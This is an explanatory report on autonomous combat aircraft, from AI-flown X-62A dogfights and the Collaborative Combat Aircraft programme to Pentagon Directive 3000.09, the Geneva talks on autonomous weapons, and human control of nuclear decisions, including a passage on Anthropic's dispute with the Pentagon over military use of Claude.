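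In September 2023, software flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to attacks in which the two jets flew nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Neither aircraft fired a weapon. The software had to obey the safety rules that human pilots follow in training, and safety pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to switch the software off. DARPA did not say who won, but said that the safety pilots did not need to switch the software off during the dogfights.

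These flights are strong evidence that AI can manoeuvre a real fighter safely at close range, which the sceptics of 2015 did not expect so soon. They are much weaker evidence of how it would perform in combat. The X-62A had no radar at the time, so the software received its opponent's position over a data link. It did not have to find the other aircraft or decide whether that aircraft was hostile, the same objection that Browne and his fellow officers made to AlphaDogfight.

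### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force is now buying loyal wingmen, unmanned jets that will fight beside crewed fighters, through its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. On 17 June 2026, it chose General Atomics and Anduril, a newer defence company, to build the first ones (Mehta and Marrow (2026), in *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen*). Both had held prototype contracts since 2024, and both prototypes first flew in the second half of 2025. The Air Force reopened the contest to Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman before choosing the same two companies again.

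The aircraft will have a combat radius of 700 nautical miles (about 1,300 kilometres). The Air Force has not chosen the software that will direct them in combat. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are still competing to supply it. The 2009 Flight Plan called for this kind of competition.

The prototypes already handle most of the flying. Anduril said that its aircraft followed a mission plan, adjusted its own controls and throttle, and returned to land when an operator pressed a button. A person gives the aircraft a task, such as patrolling an area or taking up a position ahead of a fighter, and the mission software works out the route and manoeuvres. In a test over Nevada in October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20, the current name for the jet-powered Predator C that the Air Force had once declined to develop. In combat, a person will still assign the tasks, and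 the Air Force says that a person will authorize the use of weapons. This arrangement is well short of the Flight Plan's full autonomy, but it is close to the plan's expectation that "mission directors" would command swarms after 2025.

In September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink officially named the two aircraft the FQ-42A Vengeance and the FQ-44A Fury, and set a goal of 500 CCAs by 2032 (DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026)). Captain Byrnes had also used "FQ", for an unmanned fighter, to label his imaginary aircraft in 2014. The goal is higher than the service's other recent plans, and the Air Force also wants 500 new drones to succeed the Reaper (Trevithick (2026), in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). The two goals add up to 1,000 new autonomous aircraft in about six years, the total reported in Aviation Week's *USAF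 Secretary Lays Out Aggressive Goals For Autonomous Aircraft*.

Money could again be the difficulty. Mehta and Marrow reported that the Air Force says it is meeting its target price for a CCA, about a third of that of an F-35. A recent F-35A cost $82.5 million, so each CCA would cost about $27.5 million. The service requested nearly $1 billion to buy CCAs in FY27, enough for about 36 at that price if it spent nothing on spares or ground equipment. To have 500 by the end of 2032, it would need to receive more than 80 a year from 2027, at a total cost of nearly $14 billion. The first production lot could not begin until Congress provided the FY27 money.

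If the Air Force meets the 2032 goal, its loyal wingmen will arrive about a decade later than the Flight Plan scheduled, but on time according to *RPA Vector*.

The order of missions has changed even more than the dates. The Flight Plan left defensive air combat to the last version of the MQ-M, but the first CCA's mission is air superiority, which means defeating enemy aircraft and controlling the sky. The Flight Plan did include offensive air combat among the possible jobs of a loyal wingman, but the US Air Force expected to spend years on easier missions first.

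The most likely explanation is that the Air Force's main concern changed from insurgents to countries with modern air defences. *RPA Vector* already reflected the turn towards Asia and the Pacific. A wingman also has a crewed fighter nearby whose pilot can make the difficult judgements, an advantage a lone MQ-M would not have had. Air combat may also be easier for software in one respect, because an aircraft hunting enemy fighters rarely has to tell insurgents from civilians, the hardest task Palmer identified. It must still avoid shooting down airliners.

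### Swarms, tankers and hypersonic flight

Most of the last stage is not due for two decades, but engineers have already demonstrated parts of it. In October 2016, three Navy fighters released 103 small, unarmed Perdix drones over California, and the drones flew in formation and made decisions as a group. The Air Force now wants swarming in the Reaper's successors, which it calls Massed Modular Aircraft. Aviation Week's *MQ-9 Replacement Opens Door To Futuristic Air War Concept* describes them as expendable aircraft that would launch missiles from long range. If they arrive on time, they would bring swarming into service early in the Flight Plan's last stage.

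The Flight Plan scheduled automatic refuelling for after 2025, but the Navy led the way in developing the basic technology earlier. Its experimental X-47B took fuel from a tanker automatically in April 2015, and a prototype of the MQ-25 passed fuel to a crewed fighter in 2021. The Air Force does not yet use automatic refuelling routinely.

The planners' 20-year estimate for hypersonic flight (faster than five times the speed of sound) runs until around 2029. The Air Force's X-51A flew at about Mach 5.1 in 2013 and ended its flight in the ocean, as planned. Stratolaunch's Talon-A2, an unmanned test vehicle, exceeded Mach 5 in December 2024 and again in March 2025, and landed on a runway both times. But a larger aircraft must carry the Talon-A2 aloft, and it is still far from being a combat aircraft. The public record may understate progress, because the planners expected to develop their special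 aircraft in secret.

The Pentagon is also reorganizing. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending President Trump a nominee to lead the command, which is to begin operating on 1 October 2027 (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo also ordered the services to create career fields for robotics, as the Flight Plan had proposed for UAS crews in 2009.

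The 2009 Flight Plan had suggested a joint command too, but mainly to move aircraft quickly between regional commanders. The new command would also help buy unmanned systems and get them into use across all the services. The new command needs authorization from Congress, which the Pentagon did not yet have in early December 2026. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act.

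## Were the legal and ethical questions settled first?

The Flight Plan called for policy decisions "in the near term", which it defined as FY09–10, on four questions: whether machines should be able to make lethal decisions, when commanders may use that ability, who is responsible for mistakes, and what limits apply. The Pentagon issued the main American response, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, on 21 November 2012. This was later than the Flight Plan had called for and three and a half years after its publication, but nearly 13 years before the first prototypes of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) flew.

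The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, but Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the revision did not radically change the policy.

### What the Pentagon requires

The Pentagon never gave a yes-or-no answer on whether machines should be able to choose whom to attack. The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let the people who command and operate a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to launch the weapon, so a person does not have to approve each shot. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the policy argued in War on the Rocks for dropping the language of humans in or on the loop, because he thinks it implies a constant supervision that even ordinary weapons do not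 have. The directive does not ban any type of weapon but, as an article in Lawfare explains, sets out which ones need an extra review.

When commanders may use the ability depends on whether the weapon is defined as autonomous or semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. This includes weapons that an operator can override, so the Flight Plan's human "on the loop" would be supervising an autonomous weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, but it may find and identify possible targets, suggest them to the operator, decide when to fire and guide the missile.

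An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Early prototypes can fly before the first review, because formal development starts only after engineers have reduced the main technical risks.

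Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they fire at equipment, not people, to protect bases and crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, or to defend unmanned vehicles. The last exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which can include some forms of jamming. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

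The policy is least detailed on who is responsible for mistakes. Everyone who authorizes, directs or operates these weapons must take appropriate care and obey the law of war, and Pentagon personnel remain responsible for how they use AI, so nobody can blame the machine. But the directive does not settle who is guilty if an aircraft attacks civilians even though everyone took reasonable care.

Most of the limits concern engineering and testing. A weapon must work against an enemy who adapts to it. It must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask for instructions. Lawyers must review it before the armed forces use it. The Department of Defense says that minimizing failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which does not require preventing all of them.

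The planners expected humans to be able to override the aircraft instantly at any point in a mission. The Pentagon's policy is looser on this point. It requires clear procedures for switching functions off, but not a working link to a supervisor during every attack, so senior officials could approve an aircraft that fights out of radio contact.

### An unmanned fighter under the directive

Suppose a pilot in a crewed fighter is working with an armed, unmanned one flying ahead. The unmanned aircraft detects four enemy fighters flying together and shows them on the pilot's display. The pilot selects all four and orders an attack. The unmanned aircraft then decides which to shoot first, when to fire and how to manoeuvre. This is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, because the directive lists a "particular flight of enemy aircraft" as an example of a specific target group.

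Now suppose the pilot orders the aircraft to patrol an area for an hour and shoot down any enemy fighter of a certain model. A model of aircraft does not count as a specific target group, so the machine is selecting its own targets and the weapon is autonomous. It needs both reviews, even if the pilot watches throughout and can stop any attack. Other orders would have different results:

| Order to the unmanned fighter | Type of weapon | Senior review? |
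|---|---|---|
| Attack these four aircraft | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack any fighter of this model in this area | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| The same, but the pilot can stop each attack | Autonomous, supervised | Yes, twice |
| Shoot down missiles heading for the pilot's aircraft, with the pilot able to intervene | Autonomous, supervised | No |
| Find enemy radars and jam them | Autonomous | No, if the jamming qualifies as non-lethal, non-kinetic force |

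An aircraft able to follow all five orders would need the reviews, because one autonomous mode outside the exemptions is enough to require them. The Air Force could not avoid them by buying a semi-autonomous aircraft and adding such a mode later in a software update, since the directive also covers modifications. This partly answers Anderson and Waxman's worry about updates that inspectors would never see, because Pentagon officials should see them even though foreign inspectors still wouldn't.

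If the radio link fails after the pilot has selected the four fighters, the unmanned aircraft may finish attacking them but may not attack a fifth that arrives later. The Pentagon stated this rule explicitly in 2012 and removed the sentence in 2023, but the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still leads to the same result.

Whether a review is needed depends on who chooses the target, which is not always a good guide to the danger. In the first example, the pilot may know only what the machine's software shows about the four aircraft, and will probably approve any mistake the software has made. In the second, the pilot might have chosen a stretch of ocean that no airliner crosses.

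### Did the policy lead the technology?

There is a good case that the Pentagon settled the legal and ethical questions first. Its 2012 directive, which War on the Rocks describes as the world's first policy on autonomous weapons, was in place more than a decade before the Air Force chose companies to build the CCA, so engineers have known throughout the programme which designs would need special approval. The 2023 revision made the process easier to follow by adding a flowchart and a working group to advise the armed forces. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision added no major new limits on development but turned a vague review into a procedure that officials could use.

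However, there is little evidence that the review has ever restrained anything. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, knew of no weapon that had gone through it. Human Rights Watch reported that when campaigners asked in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or perhaps the reviews were secret. Developers may also have kept a human choosing the targets to avoid the paperwork, in which case the policy did have an effect.

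Some officers also thought the rules were stricter than they were. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that Pentagon policy required a human to authorize each engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says this is wrong. If many of his colleagues believed the same, the misunderstanding may have held back autonomous weapons more than the directive did, and clearer rules would make such weapons more likely. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the directive's 2023 version with Human Rights Watch, warned that it could make it easier to develop these weapons instead of controlling their development.

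The Pentagon decided who must approve an autonomous weapon before it had an aircraft that needed approval, so in that sense policy came first. But the planners had wanted leaders to decide whether machines should have this power and who would be responsible for their mistakes, and the Pentagon left most of that to whoever reviews each weapon. The approval process is also department policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

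### Pressure on the policy in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A presidential memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09 (Tan 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). Tan was writing on 24 July, so the deadline fell in late October at the latest. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

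Tan describes a disagreement over what "autonomous weapon" means, and argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. The wording matters because it determines whether a weapon needs senior review. If the Pentagon allowed a model of aircraft to count as a specific target group, the unmanned fighter on patrol would be classed as semi-autonomous and need no senior review. The aircraft would be no different, and the standard of human judgment could stay the same.

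A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic raised the question of whether a supplier may set stricter limits on military use of its technology than the Pentagon does. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

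Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed less about autonomous weapons than this suggests. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that leading AI companies do not oppose such weapons in principle but think the technology is not ready. The Pentagon's reviewers are also supposed to reject weapons that are not reliable enough, so the dispute was largely about who should judge reliability. Anthropic knows its models' weaknesses better than a general does. But a company that can veto particular military uses makes decisions that voters would normally expect their government to make, and the Air Force would struggle to plan around a supplier that might change its mind.

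OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, signed its own contract with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, named human responsibility for the use of force as one of the company's main safety principles. He also reportedly told employees that OpenAI does not get to make operational decisions. The company can screen requests with classifiers, programs that detect forbidden uses. But according to Transformer, a source told The Verge that the classifiers could not confirm whether a person had reviewed an attack before it happened. If a supplier cannot check whether its customer is keeping a contractual promise of human control, the promise gives little assurance.

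### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026. The treaty's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 November, was the last good chance to meet that deadline.

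Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules and only about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel. In October, 50 states had proposed 25 days of negotiations during 2027, with a draft ready by the end of that year. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

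The United States preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with existing humanitarian law, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). The Pentagon already works this way. The approach has some logic, since the law of war applies to every weapon and other countries could not easily verify a limit on software. Its weakness is that each government would judge its own weapons, often in secret.

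The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a decision to hold two more years of talks. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that delegates weakened the text overnight. At about 2 a.m., the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both the verb and the contents, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to an advocacy group, also blames the United States for gradually weakening earlier drafts, but says Russia held out at the end.

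States now have until 2028 to produce an instrument, but they have not settled what legal force it will have. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could take a more pessimistic view. Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate one outside the convention, as other governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States joined neither treaty, and a similar one on autonomous weapons would not bind the Air Force unless the United States joined it.

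### Nuclear weapons

The planners had warned that the technology for unmanned nuclear strike might be ready before the safeguards. The U.S. Air Force assigned its headquarters office for nuclear matters to work out, with the Joint Staff and regional commanders, what part unmanned aircraft should play in such strikes.

Political leaders later answered this question much more directly for nuclear weapons than for conventional ones. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. The next month, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

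Leaders probably found these commitments easier to make because autonomy offers so little benefit in nuclear decisions. A faster decision can save a fighter pilot's life, but a president deciding whether to start a nuclear war needs more time, and acting on a false alarm could kill millions of people. The commitments still allow software to sort the warning data that reaches the president. They also differ in strength. A later administration can abandon the 2022 promise, and the agreement with Xi is not a treaty, but only Congress can repeal the policy it wrote into law.
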